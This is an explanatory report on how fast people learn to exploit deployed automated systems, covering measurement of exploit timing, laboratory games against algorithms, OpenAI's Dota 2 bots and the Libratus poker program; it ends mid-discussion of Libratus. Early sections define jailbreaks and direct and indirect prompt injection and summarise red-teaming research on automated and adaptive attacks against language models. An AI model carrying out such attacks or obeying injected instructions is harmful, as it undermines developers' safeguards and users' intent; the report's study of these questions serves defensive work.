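# How fast humans learn to exploit deployed automated systems

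## What counts as exploiting an automated system, and how is the speed measured?

People who deal with the same automated system repeatedly often find a way to make it fail in their favour. A card player notices that a poker program folds to any very large bet, a mass mailer finds a spelling that gets past a spam filter, or somebody works out a phrasing that gets a chatbot to answer a question its developer trained it to refuse. Others can then copy the trick, and the owner must change the system or accept the losses. How long people take to find a trick matters to anyone who releases a system to the public, because the owner has only that long to find and fix the weakness first. This time is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as a trick, which event to start timing from, and whether elapsed time is the right measure at all.

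### Exploits, skill, accidents and break-ins

An exploit is a repeatable way to make an automated system fail to the user's advantage. A user is anyone whose actions reach the system, including a stranger who writes a web page that the system later reads. This definition is close to what Schneier (2021) calls a hack in *The Coming AI Hackers*: something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Schneier's hacker follows the system's rules but subverts their purpose. Only the rules the machine enforces count here, so an exploit may still breach a website's terms of service.

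An exploit, unlike a lucky accident, is repeatable. If the poker program crashes and forfeits a hand, its opponent has an exploit only if she can make it crash again. Schneier draws a related line between a bug, which is any mistake in a system, and a vulnerability, which is a mistake that someone can trigger on purpose and profit from. A typing error in the 2017 American tax law left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. It was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to lower their own taxes.

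How often a trick must work depends on what its user gains from each success. A spammer may be content if one message in fifty gets through, while a tournament player needs far better odds. Studies therefore differ in when they count an exploit as discovered. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on automated attacks, counted a test case as broken if at least one attempt on it succeeded. This measure records a first success but gives little information about how reliably the attack works.

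Exploitation is harder to separate from skill, because a strong player can beat a weak program without finding a flaw specific to it. One test is whether the same behaviour would work against another competent opponent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran something close to this test in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers trained a blocker against one particular runner. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never learned to block, yet the runner lost 86% of the time, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the contorted blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse against a normal one. The contorted blocker's wins therefore came from a weakness in how that runner reacted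 to what it saw. Real cases are often more mixed, because a person may need considerable ordinary skill to carry out an exploit.

Breaking into the computer that runs a system is also different from exploiting the system itself. Someone who steals an administrator's password and rewrites the poker program has not found a flaw in how it plays. The US standards agency NIST draws a similar boundary in its terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which reserves that term for attacks on the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. Conventional software security is still worth borrowing from, because its practitioners have kept dated records of weaknesses for decades and have learned how such records can be misleading.

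### Terms for systems and attackers

A system has a fixed policy if its behaviour rule does not change while people are trying to beat it. The rule may be complicated and may involve chance, as long as nobody updates it. Gleave and colleagues point out that trained models are usually fixed after release, and that operators of safety-critical systems deliberately freeze a model once they have validated it, so that retraining cannot introduce new problems.

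Freezing the system turns the attacker's two-player game into a one-player problem. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state *s*, the attacker's move *a*, and the system's move *b*, written T(*s*, *a*, *b*). If *b* always comes from the same rule, the attacker can treat that rule as part of the surroundings, so the next state depends only on *s* and *a*, written T′(*s*, *a*). Whatever the attacker learned about the system yesterday still holds today.

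Developers train many game programs through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. The robots above trained this way for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps, against older versions of their opponents. Because such practice partners resemble one another, a program can finish training without encountering many kinds of odd behaviour. An attacker still has to find the particular odd behaviour that works, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp beat the runner less than 1% of the time.

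The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the system on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. The examples often come from a red team, which is a group of people or programs that the owner engages to attack the system and expose weaknesses that need repair. Wallace and colleagues combined adversarial training with self-play. They rewarded an attacking model for making other models fail, and rewarded the defending models for resisting while still finishing their original task, so each side's progress made the other's training harder.

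An adaptive attacker studies the current defence and changes the attack to fit it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the common practice of testing a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, which shows only that the defence stops attacks people had already thought of. They say they wanted to know whether a defence breaks, not how hard it is to break, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power. Because this assumption is normal in security research, many published breaks come with no usable figure for speed.

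A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a language model set aside the instructions it was given. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by who is involved. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Wallace and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, calling it "direct" when the user types the overriding text and "indirect" when the text is planted in a web page or file that the model reads.

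### The stages of an exploit's life

Suppose a website releases a poker program on day 0. On day 4 a player suspects that it folds too readily. By day 9 she has a betting pattern that consistently wins money. She keeps it to herself until day 30, when she describes it on a forum, and within a week hundreds of people are using it. On day 41 the owner installs a patch, a change meant to stop the known exploit. On day 43 someone finds a variation that beats the patched program.

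How long the program lasted depends on which two events are used to measure it. The first working exploit came nine days after release, which is the discovery time, but the exploit didn't appear on the forum until day 30. It worked for 32 days before the patch and was public for the last 11 of them. The patched version lasted two days. All of these figures are correct, but a comparison between systems is meaningful only if it uses the same two events for each. For this reason, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) keep three separate measures of patching speed in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, a study of software vulnerabilities from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The measures start when someone discovers the flaw, when the vendor hears of it and when the public does.

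Spread, meaning how an exploit passes from its finder to other people, can come long after discovery. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite work by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş on 18 software vulnerabilities that attackers were using before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterward their volume rose by as much as five orders of magnitude.

The last stage, the first exploit of the patched system, restarts the measurement of discovery time, but attackers now know the system better. When Gleave and colleagues gave a victim further training against the opponent that had beaten it, the victim learned to cope with that opponent. Running the same search again found a new opponent that won by physically getting in the victim's way. This was closer to ordinary play, and the researchers took it as a hint that repeated rounds of patching might protect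 against a range of attacks.

Few of these moments can be dated reliably. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities for which there was evidence of exploitation. They found a public disclosure date for 98% of them, a patch date for under 16%, and no date for when the vendor first heard of the problem for any of them. Most of the exploitation dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and one catalogue listed 287 flaws on the day it opened. Such a date is at best an upper limit on when exploitation began, which may have been years earlier. First suspicion is probably even less well documented, since a player with a hunch has no reason to write it down.

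The measured speed also depends on which average is used. In a study by Allen Householder and colleagues that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite, the median time until someone published code for exploiting a vulnerability was 2 days and the mean was 91 days. A minority of very slow cases can produce that gap, and reporting only one of the two numbers would be misleading.

### Days, person-hours, attempts and computing power

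Exposure means the chances people have had to try things on a system. Calendar days are the easiest unit to find and often the worst. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, took up the problem by comparing security with engineering reliability. Engineers may rate the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor by failures per demand, because a quiet year in which nothing called on it tells them little. Deliberate attack raises the same difficulty in a stronger form, as a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, a quantity that would take in money, hours, experience and ability. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

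R(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that it withstands an attack costing effort *e*. How quickly effort arrives in calendar time is then a separate question, and one about the attackers more than the system.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. System A is a game program on a website, where 4,000 people a day play it for half an hour each, in ten-minute games. Someone finds an exploit after 3 days. System B is a document filter. Five employees of one company try to get past it for four hours a day, with a script that submits 100 variations an hour for each of them. They succeed after 60 days. System A uses three minutes of processor time per game, and System B uses 3.6 seconds per document.

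| Exposure before the first exploit | System A | System B | Which lasted longer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar days | 3 | 60 | B |
| Person-hours | 6,000 | 1,200 | A |
| Attempts | 36,000 | 120,000 | B |
| Processor-hours spent responding | 1,800 | 120 | A |

B lasted twenty times as many days as A, mostly because far fewer people were trying to exploit it. A's crowd puts in 2,000 person-hours a day and would reach the 1,200 that B withstood in about 14 hours, while B's five employees, at 20 person-hours a day, would need 300 days to reach the 6,000 that A withstood. An owner who wants to know when exploitation will start still needs a figure in days, and has to estimate the size of the crowd to get it.

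That conversion is accurate only if every person-hour is equally productive, which is rarely true. Littlewood and colleagues note that attackers learn off-line or by practising on a different system, and that effort doesn't appear in the target's logs. They also observe that failed attempts have value. Someone who has tried half of all possible passwords without success could sell that information to a buyer, who would then need to try only the rest. A thousand attempts should therefore achieve more when attackers share their results than when they work separately and repeat one another's mistakes.

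Counting attempts is a similarly flawed way to measure speed, even when a machine makes them. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could use each reply to refine its attack than when it made independent tries. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

Computing power is a convenient measure when the attacker is a program. Gleave and colleagues reported that their adversaries trained for less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the victims. There is no obvious equivalent for a person who thinks about the problem on the way to work. Where the evidence allows, each case should therefore report speed in several units and describe who was trying to exploit the system and whether they talked to each other.

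### What the record leaves out

Records of exploits have gaps. Christey and Martin, who each helped to run a large public database of software flaws, describe in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) how the gaps arise. Researchers pick the products they like, look for the kinds of flaw they know how to find, and publish some of the results. Database staff see some of what is published and enter the part that meets their criteria. One prominent researcher into industrial control systems stopped publishing flaws altogether because keeping them private gave his new business an edge. Anyone who makes money from a weakness has the same motive, so the most profitable exploits may well be the worst recorded. Owners also miss some breaches, which Littlewood and colleagues allow for. A system can therefore look sturdier than it was, because its first known exploit may have followed several, or many, that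 went unrecorded.

News coverage biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because reporters are more likely to write about a program that is exploited within hours of release than one that nobody has beaten after two years. For example, users might exploit 10 of 100 systems within a week and 30 more within a year, leaving 60 unexploited. If reporters cover all 10 of the quick cases, 3 of the slower ones and none of the 60, a reader will find 13 cases and conclude that about three-quarters of systems are exploited within a week, when the true share is a tenth. Looking for systems that lasted and recording them as open intervals, such as "at least two years so far", partly corrects this bias, though Bonhomme and Dulaunoy caution that an absence of evidence of exploitation does not establish that none took place.

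Counting rules can distort the results as much as missing cases. Christey and Martin point out that one database may file ten related flaws under a single entry and another under ten. The same choice arises when a variation on an old exploit works against a patched system, because it can be counted as a new exploit found in two days or as the old one, which the patch never really stopped. Clerical errors can also distort the results. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement came from a data collector that had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. After they corrected this, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers had apparently used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

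## How fast do people learn to beat an algorithm in the laboratory?

Laboratory experiments avoid most of the gaps in these records. The experimenter knows when each person first played against the program, sees every attempt, including the failures, and usually knows the program's weakness in advance. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, mostly to test theories of how people learn, so few were designed to measure how long people take to beat a program. Each round of a game is one attempt, though, so learning can still be measured in attempts.

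### Five programs in a market game

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, set people against five programs in a Cournot duopoly, a textbook market in which two firms sell the same product. In each round both firms decide how much to produce without seeing the other's choice, and the more they produce between them, the lower the price. In this version a unit cost 1 to make and sold for 109 minus the combined output. A firm that produced *q* units against a rival's *r* therefore earned

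profit = (108 − *q* − *r*) × *q*,

as long as the price stayed above zero. If both firms produce 36 units, each earns 1,296 and neither can do better by changing its own quantity alone. Economists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, and 1,296 a round is a reasonable yardstick for how well a person did.

The experiment ran from November 2003 to March 2004 with 681 people, 50 in a laboratory in Bonn and the rest on the internet. Each game lasted 40 rounds, and laboratory participants played two games of roughly fifteen minutes each. Internet players could come back as often as they liked, and one played 31 times. Everyone knew that the rival was a computer running a fixed algorithm, but the researchers didn't tell them which of the five it was. All five had a fixed policy, though the quantities they chose responded to the person's play.

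| Rule | How the program set its next quantity | Average quantity, person / program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best response | The most profitable answer to the person's last quantity | 52 / 28 |
| Fictitious play | The most profitable answer to the person's whole record, with every past round counting equally | 46 / 32 |
| Trial and error | Four units up or down, in the same direction while profit rose and in the other when it fell | 49 / 32 |
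| Reinforcement | A random draw that favoured quantities with high past earnings, and their near neighbours | 47 / 36 |
| Imitation | A copy of whichever firm's last quantity earned more | 46 / 48 |

The averages come from the internet games in which players could see the full history. People in a pilot study had found it too easy to guess what the program was doing, so the researchers added random noise to every rule except reinforcement, which was already random.

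People began earning more than the best-response program almost immediately and stayed ahead for the rest of the game. They gained a similar lead over fictitious play, but much more gradually. These results average over all players, including those on a repeat game, and earning more than the program is easier than earning more than 1,296. First-time players averaged slightly less than 1,296 against best response, fictitious play and trial and error, probably because many of them produced so much that they reduced both firms' profits. On repeat games, the average rose above 1,296 against best response and fictitious play. Some of that improvement may be due to selection, since the internet players chose whether to return.

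### Strategic teaching

The usual way to beat these programs was to produce a large quantity and keep producing it. Suppose the best-response program opens with 40 units and the person with 54. She earns (108 − 54 − 40) × 54 = 756, when 34 units would have earned her 1,156. In round 2 the program produces its best response to 54, which is (108 − 54) / 2 = 27, so she earns (108 − 54 − 27) × 54 = 1,458 and the program earns 729. If she stays at 54, the program stays near 27, and she earns 162 more per round than in equilibrium. By round 4 she has recovered the 400 she gave up in round 1.

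Economists call this strategic teaching. A player gives up profit now to change what the opponent does later. This takes some discipline, because when the program produces 27, her most profitable quantity for a single round is about 40, which would earn 1,640. The program would then raise its quantity to 34, and her advantage would be gone. The most successful player against this program chose 55 in all 40 rounds.

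Another participant found something better, a cycle of four quantities with only slight variations. Leaving out the noise, it works like this:

| Person's quantity | Program's quantity | Person's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Producing 108 units drives the price to zero, and the program's best response is to produce nothing. The person then has three profitable rounds while the program's output recovers. Profit averages 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle (108, 68, 54, 41). This person played the program three times, for a total of 120 rounds, and left two comments, "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

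A fictitious-play program takes longer to teach because it responds to the average of all the player's past moves. If a player has produced 36 for ten rounds and then switches to 54, the best-response program drops to 27 one round later. After ten rounds at 54, her average has only reached 45, and the fictitious-play program is still producing 31 or 32.

Few people taught the programs consistently, which the averages don't show. Dürsch and colleagues counted players as leaders if they produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the best-response program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players met that standard. There is some evidence that others taught the program in less regular ways. Repeat players earned more against it than a simulated opponent that was given the program's exact next quantity, including noise, but did not account for the effect of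 its own choices on later rounds. Players could not have done this by prediction alone, so they must have been influencing the program.

People also use such tactics on each other, and this doesn't always harm the other player. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) cites an experiment by Hyndman and colleagues in which some players used teaching to help their opponents reach an equilibrium.

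### Why imitation held out

Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. The imitation program therefore copies the larger quantity. If the person produces 54 units and the program produces 40, she earns 756 and it earns 560. In the next round the program also produces 54, the price falls to cost, and neither firm earns anything. If she cuts back to 27 while the program produces 40, the program earns more than she does and keeps producing 40. Any lead she gains lasts one round unless she raises her output again, and each increase brings the market closer to zero profit.

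People earned less than half as much against imitation as against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. Even the best players didn't reach 1,296, although a programming error had made the imitator slightly less aggressive than intended. Some repeat players tried restraint, apparently hoping the program would copy them. The share who began with five rounds of 30 units or fewer rose from 1% to 16%. Profits improved a little but were still lower than against any other program. The 2010 journal version, *Rage against the machines* by Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, likewise concludes that people could exploit every rule except imitation.

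The imitator's own profits, however, fell as the game went on. Fictitious play earned the most of the five programs, settling at more than 1,000 a round even though people exploited it, so an owner who cared about profit would have done better with it than with the imitator.

The highest scores had little to do with exploits. Nine of the ten best results came against the reinforcement program, whose random choices occasionally settled on very low quantities. The overall winner averaged 2,117 a round by luck, because the program got stuck at around 10 units. The winner was a first-time player who could see only the previous round and described the method as a rule of thumb.

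### Patterns that people miss

A program can also be weak because it is predictable. In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, Shachat and Swarthout (2003) had 102 students play 200 rounds each of a game with two choices, Left and Right. One player won 1 token if both chose Left, 2 tokens if both chose Right and nothing otherwise, and the other player lost the same amount. A player who chooses Left at random two-thirds of the time cannot be exploited. The students faced programs that chose Left at fixed rates between 19% and 91%, and knew only that they were playing against a "decision maker".

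On average, the students raised their earnings when the program's rate was more than about fifteen percentage points away from two-thirds. When the rate was closer than that, most of them didn't. Over the last 100 rounds, 33 of the 102 students had not moved clearly toward the better choice.

This result is partly explained by the small reward for exploiting the program and the difficulty of detecting its pattern. Against a program that chooses Left 75% of the time, the winning player's best policy is to choose Left always, which earns 0.75 tokens a round instead of 0.67. A token was worth ten cents, so perfect play earned less than one extra cent per round. A standard statistical test (one-sided, at the 5% level) needs about 190 rounds for an 80% chance of telling 75% from two-thirds, but only about 20 rounds to tell 91% from two-thirds. People who keep no written record presumably need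 more rounds than the test does.

That does not explain every failure. In the losing role, some students failed to gain against programs that chose Left as rarely as 30% of the time, even though they could have cut their losses by more than half by always choosing Left themselves. Others in the same role came close to the best possible result.

In a 1962 experiment by Lieberman, described in Shachat and Swarthout's *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (2008), the experimenter played an unexploitable mix for 100 rounds and then switched to an exploitable one without telling anyone. Players made the better choice about 20% of the time right after the switch and about 70% of the time by the end of another 100 rounds. A cautious player would also have favoured that choice, so exploitation may not account for the whole shift. The same paper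 covers three experiments in which people played zero-sum games against variants of fictitious play. People generally beat these programs, and in Messick's 1967 experiment they earned more against a program with a five-round memory than against one with a memory of every round.

In Shachat and Swarthout's 2008 experiment, pairs played each other for 23 rounds before the software silently replaced each person's opponent with a learning program. In most conditions, people's choices did not differ noticeably from those of people who kept playing a human. The programs detected imbalances in human play more sensitively than people did, but responded too weakly to profit from them. Humans earned more than the programs did in the same role in two of six comparisons, which the researchers attributed mainly to the programs' weak responses rather than to better human play.

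March reviewed 90 experiments with computer players in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published in a journal as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021). People often learned to exploit the programs, including ones that adapted to them, and often started with little information. But in two studies of a continuous double auction, a market where buyers and sellers can post and accept offers at any moment, sophisticated programs outperformed people. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues studied a program that learned quickly enough to adapt within a normal session, which they put at 100 rounds at most. They found that it did as well as people or better.

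A program can also teach its human opponents to cooperate. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) discusses strategies that set incentives under which a rational rival has to cooperate, and cites long laboratory games in which human players eventually cooperated.

Little of the literature in March's survey bears on how fast people learn. The great majority of the 90 studies could not measure how long people take to discover a program's behavior, because they told participants in detail how it would behave. About half used programs that followed an equilibrium strategy, which usually has few weaknesses to exploit.

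### Willingness to exploit a machine

People also seem more willing to exploit machines than each other. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with a similar duopoly in which people played people, where the average quantity was about 9% below the equilibrium level. Against the programs, it was more than 33% above that level, or 17% above in the laboratory, where participants earned money for their profits.

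Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested only people's willingness to exploit an AI, since there was no hidden rule to discover. In one game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player with none. Across the nine experiments, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated less with the AI, though only when that served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

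This result did not hold in Japan. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran two of the games with 600 people there and compared them with 604 people from the earlier American experiments. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans and reported similar feelings about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit machines too, though perhaps to a lesser degree. How readily people exploit a system may therefore depend on where they live, although a single choice for a bonus of at most about two dollars is weak evidence of how people would treat a commercial product.

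*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a 2026 experiment with 1,152 people, gave language-model agents a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona in games where the players could talk first. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as human partners did. They occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, as the human players did, so unconditional cooperation may be what leads people to take advantage of an agent. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on research in which people trusted and cooperated less when they knew AI was making a partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. Both experiments measured cooperation, so they don't show how long people would need to find a repeatable weakness in a language model.

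### Small stakes, short sessions and simple games

The rewards in these experiments were tiny. Laboratory participants in the duopoly received 1 euro per 9,000 points, so a player who holds at 54 for a whole game earns about 66 cents more than one who settles for equilibrium. Even at this scale, the form of payment changed behaviour. People paid according to their profits produced 42 units on average, while people paid a flat 10 euros produced 48. It is hard to say from this what someone would do with a month's income at stake. One internet player cared enough about the public high-score table to hack the researchers' server and try to change it. Although this was a break-in rather than an exploit, it suggests that a motivated person will not necessarily stick to the moves an experimenter intended.

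Short sessions probably make programs look harder to exploit than they are. A student who misses a slight bias in 200 rounds might find it in 20,000, and professional players who face game-playing bots have the time and money to keep looking. The simplicity of the games has the opposite effect, because participants picked one number between 0 and 110, or one of two buttons, and saw the result immediately. Most deployed systems accept far more kinds of input and give slower or vaguer feedback, so the first few rounds of a duopoly game are a poor guide to how long it would take to find a weakness in a deployed system.

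Participants also worked alone. Internet players could see from the high-score table that somebody had done better, but not how, so exploits had little chance to spread. Nobody patched the programs between games. These experiments therefore measure how quickly one person can find a weakness in an unchanging system. They provide almost no evidence about crowds that share their discoveries or owners who respond to them.

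## How long did game-playing bots hold out against the public?

In public trials of game-playing bots, unlike in the laboratory studies, players compare notes and owners repair the bots. The best-documented trials took place between 2017 and 2019. The AI developer OpenAI let the public try to beat two of its programs for the video game Dota 2, and Carnegie Mellon University had four poker professionals play for twenty days against a program that changed each night. Within days, people had found several ways to beat the earlier Dota program. Its successor and the poker program did much better, for reasons that are only partly clear.

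Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base along three lanes, past defensive towers. In the one-on-one version, two heroes fight over a single lane, and the first to kill the other twice or destroy a tower wins.

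### The one-on-one bot in August 2017

*More on Dota 2* (2017) gives an almost daily account of the first games between professionals and OpenAI's one-on-one bot, which had learned through self-play. They took place during the week of the game's world championship. On Monday 7 August, the bot won eight of nine games against three players. It lost the other to Pajkatt, who had bought a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can use them to heal. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself during it. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training that week.

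The three players who faced the bot on Monday all thought that Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, would work out how to beat it. Arteezy, who lost to it 10–0 on Wednesday, thought so too. On Thursday Sumail lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. He also played Wednesday's version and won two of three games, so the extra day of training may explain much of the difference, although nine games are too few to be sure.

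OpenAI also set up the bot at a public event at the championship, where people played more than 1,000 games against it and tried to win by any means. By 16 August, OpenAI had published the three kinds of exploit that worked.

One way to beat the bot was to walk up to its creeps as they appeared, get them to give chase, and repeat this with each new wave. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower fell by attrition. Other players opened with two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which together made them much faster than the bot. This gave them a quick first kill, and they had to use that lead to get a second. The third method was to kill the bot at the very start of the game with three to five razes in quick succession. A raze is a spell that strikes at a fixed distance from the caster, so landing several takes a lot of skill. The players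 who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, on a scale where 58% of players are below 3,000.

The raze attack may not have been an exploit, since the same burst of accurate spells would probably kill a human opponent too. Collecting creeps is much more clearly an exploit.

OpenAI did not say how many games people won or how soon the first win came. If games averaged ten minutes, people played for about 170 person-hours in total, which is very little time to find three ways to beat a program that had just beaten some of the best players in the world.

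### Why practice against copies left gaps

Self-play does remove some weaknesses. On the Wednesday of the championship, OpenAI tested a new version that lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps, and the researchers considered going back to an older one. The lost health turned out to be bait that drew other copies of the bot into attacking too aggressively. After more self-play, the copies learned to counter it. In the meantime, the researchers used Monday's bot for the first wave only and finished joining the two programs twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

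This process works only when one of the copies happens to try the tactic that exploits the weakness. During training, the bot could buy only from a few dozen sets of items that OpenAI had approved. None included an early wand, so no copy could learn to expect one. The fast opening with the orb and the wind lace may have worked for a similar reason, since OpenAI expected the fix to be similar.

A copy of the bot could have led creeps around the map during training, but it earned rewards for killing creeps and heroes. A copy that wandered off would have given up those rewards long before the tower fell, which is probably why the trick didn't emerge in self-play. A person at a public event who only wants to see the bot lose has no such rewards to give up.

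One remedy is to add random variation to the practice games. *OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that the company's first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but got confused against humans. The researchers then began to randomly vary the characters' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent started to beat people. Later, one tester was consistently beating the one-on-one bot, but began to lose after the researchers increased the variation. This is a broader repair than adding a magic wand to a list, because the researchers didn't need to know what the tester was doing.

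### OpenAI Five meets the internet

OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side game, trained with the same random variations as the one-on-one bot and some new ones. It also used about a hundred times as much computing power, by OpenAI's figures. It played a restricted game, with 17 of the more than 100 heroes.

People had been studying earlier versions of OpenAI Five for months before the public could play it. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against a strong human team but lost the last game, for which the audience had deliberately given it a poor set of heroes (OpenAI, *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, 2018). PC Gamer noted in *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that the humans could often escape by turning invisible. Later that month the program lost two games to top teams. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018 results* that the program needed more training and fewer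 hand-written rules.

On 13 April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and OpenAI announced that anyone would soon be able to play it. In *OpenAI Finals*, a blog post from the next day, Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a simple strategy that the program had trouble handling. OpenAI (2019) described the public event, Arena, as a test of how far people could exploit the program or otherwise beat it reliably. Arena ran for 78 hours, from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched learning off, so everyone faced the same fixed policy.

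OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 and losing 42, a loss rate of 0.6%. However, the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had begun. Without those games, it lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.0%. This is a better measure of how people did when they played to the end, though it slightly overstates how often people could beat the program, because many teams left when they were already losing.

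GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the event. With five people to a team and perhaps half an hour to a game, players had put in at most about 1,150 person-hours by then, and less if many teams left early. Only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games.

ONE Esports identifies the first winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations of cheating by human players. It doesn't say who made the allegations or what the players supposedly did. If Alpha Red had used software that interfered with the game itself, its win would be closer to a break-in than an exploit. Excluding that win would delay the first human victory by hundreds of games at most, since two other teams won within the first 1,000 games, and would barely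 affect the overall loss rate.

### One team's ten wins

A single win may reflect only skill. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 wins, and one of them won ten games in a row. The other 28 had the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Press reports of the shorter streaks are inconsistent. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams each won three in a row, but the remaining 25 teams won at least one game each, which would bring the total to at least 44, not 42.

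The streak of ten is hard to explain as luck. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten straight about once in a thousand attempts, and teams with at least one win averaged only 24%. According to ONE Esports, the team used the same strategy throughout, spreading out along the lanes and avoiding large fights, where the program was strongest. The players killed the program's creeps before they reached the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program had trouble finishing the game. The humans used invisibility to slip in, damage buildings and escape. Once the Ancient was exposed, they used items bought for the purpose to destroy it quickly, and the program was slow to defend it.

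Some of these openings came from scripted parts of the program. A script decided when to buy healing items and wards, which are devices that let a team see parts of the map, according to nadipity, an OpenAI team member who answered questions on Reddit during the event. Other team members said that the program had learned to place wards, but much less well than they had expected. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but thought that the program could learn to deal with invisibility. Spectators had noticed the trouble with invisibility eight months earlier. The winning team probably succeeded partly because of what people had learned from older versions, in which case the exploit relied on more exposure to the program than the 78 hours of Arena.

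Players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and the chat service Discord, but hardly any other team won repeatedly, so knowing the strategy was evidently not enough. The 115 people who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, well inside the top 1% of players, and each team of five had to carry out the plan together for most of an hour. The results support Brockman's statement that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that are common in hand-programmed bots.

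OpenAI Five's results against the public don't establish that it was close to unbeatable. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch in about two months, and it won more than 98% of its games against the version that had played the public. The new version had trained only against itself, so its wins came from stronger general play. Much better play than OpenAI Five's was possible, but human teams did not reach that level in four days.

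### Overnight repairs at the poker table

Unlike the two Dota programs, which stayed the same while the public played them, the poker program Libratus changed during its match. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it to play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Starting on 11 January 2017, four specialists in the game played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. They shared $200,000, of which each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four.

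The prize gave the professionals a reason to keep secrets from one another, but Spice and Allen (2017) reported midway through the match, in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, that the players pooled their findings every day. They also spent hours each night going over the day's hands, according to TribLive's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*. Jimmy Chou, one of the four, said that any weakness they found was gone the next day.

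The repairs dealt with bet sizes. No program could prepare a reply to every possible bet, so Libratus worked out its early play in advance for a selection of sizes and rounded any other bet to a nearby one. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but larger gaps are expensive. Suppose an opponent bets $150 into a $200 pot and a program responds as if the bet were $100. Ignoring any later betting, calling $100 for a final pot of $400 breaks even with a 25% chance of winning. The real call costs $150 for a final pot of $500, which takes a 30% chance. The program will lose money on average when it calls with a hand whose chance of winning is between 25% and 30%, and an opponent who notices can keep betting $150.

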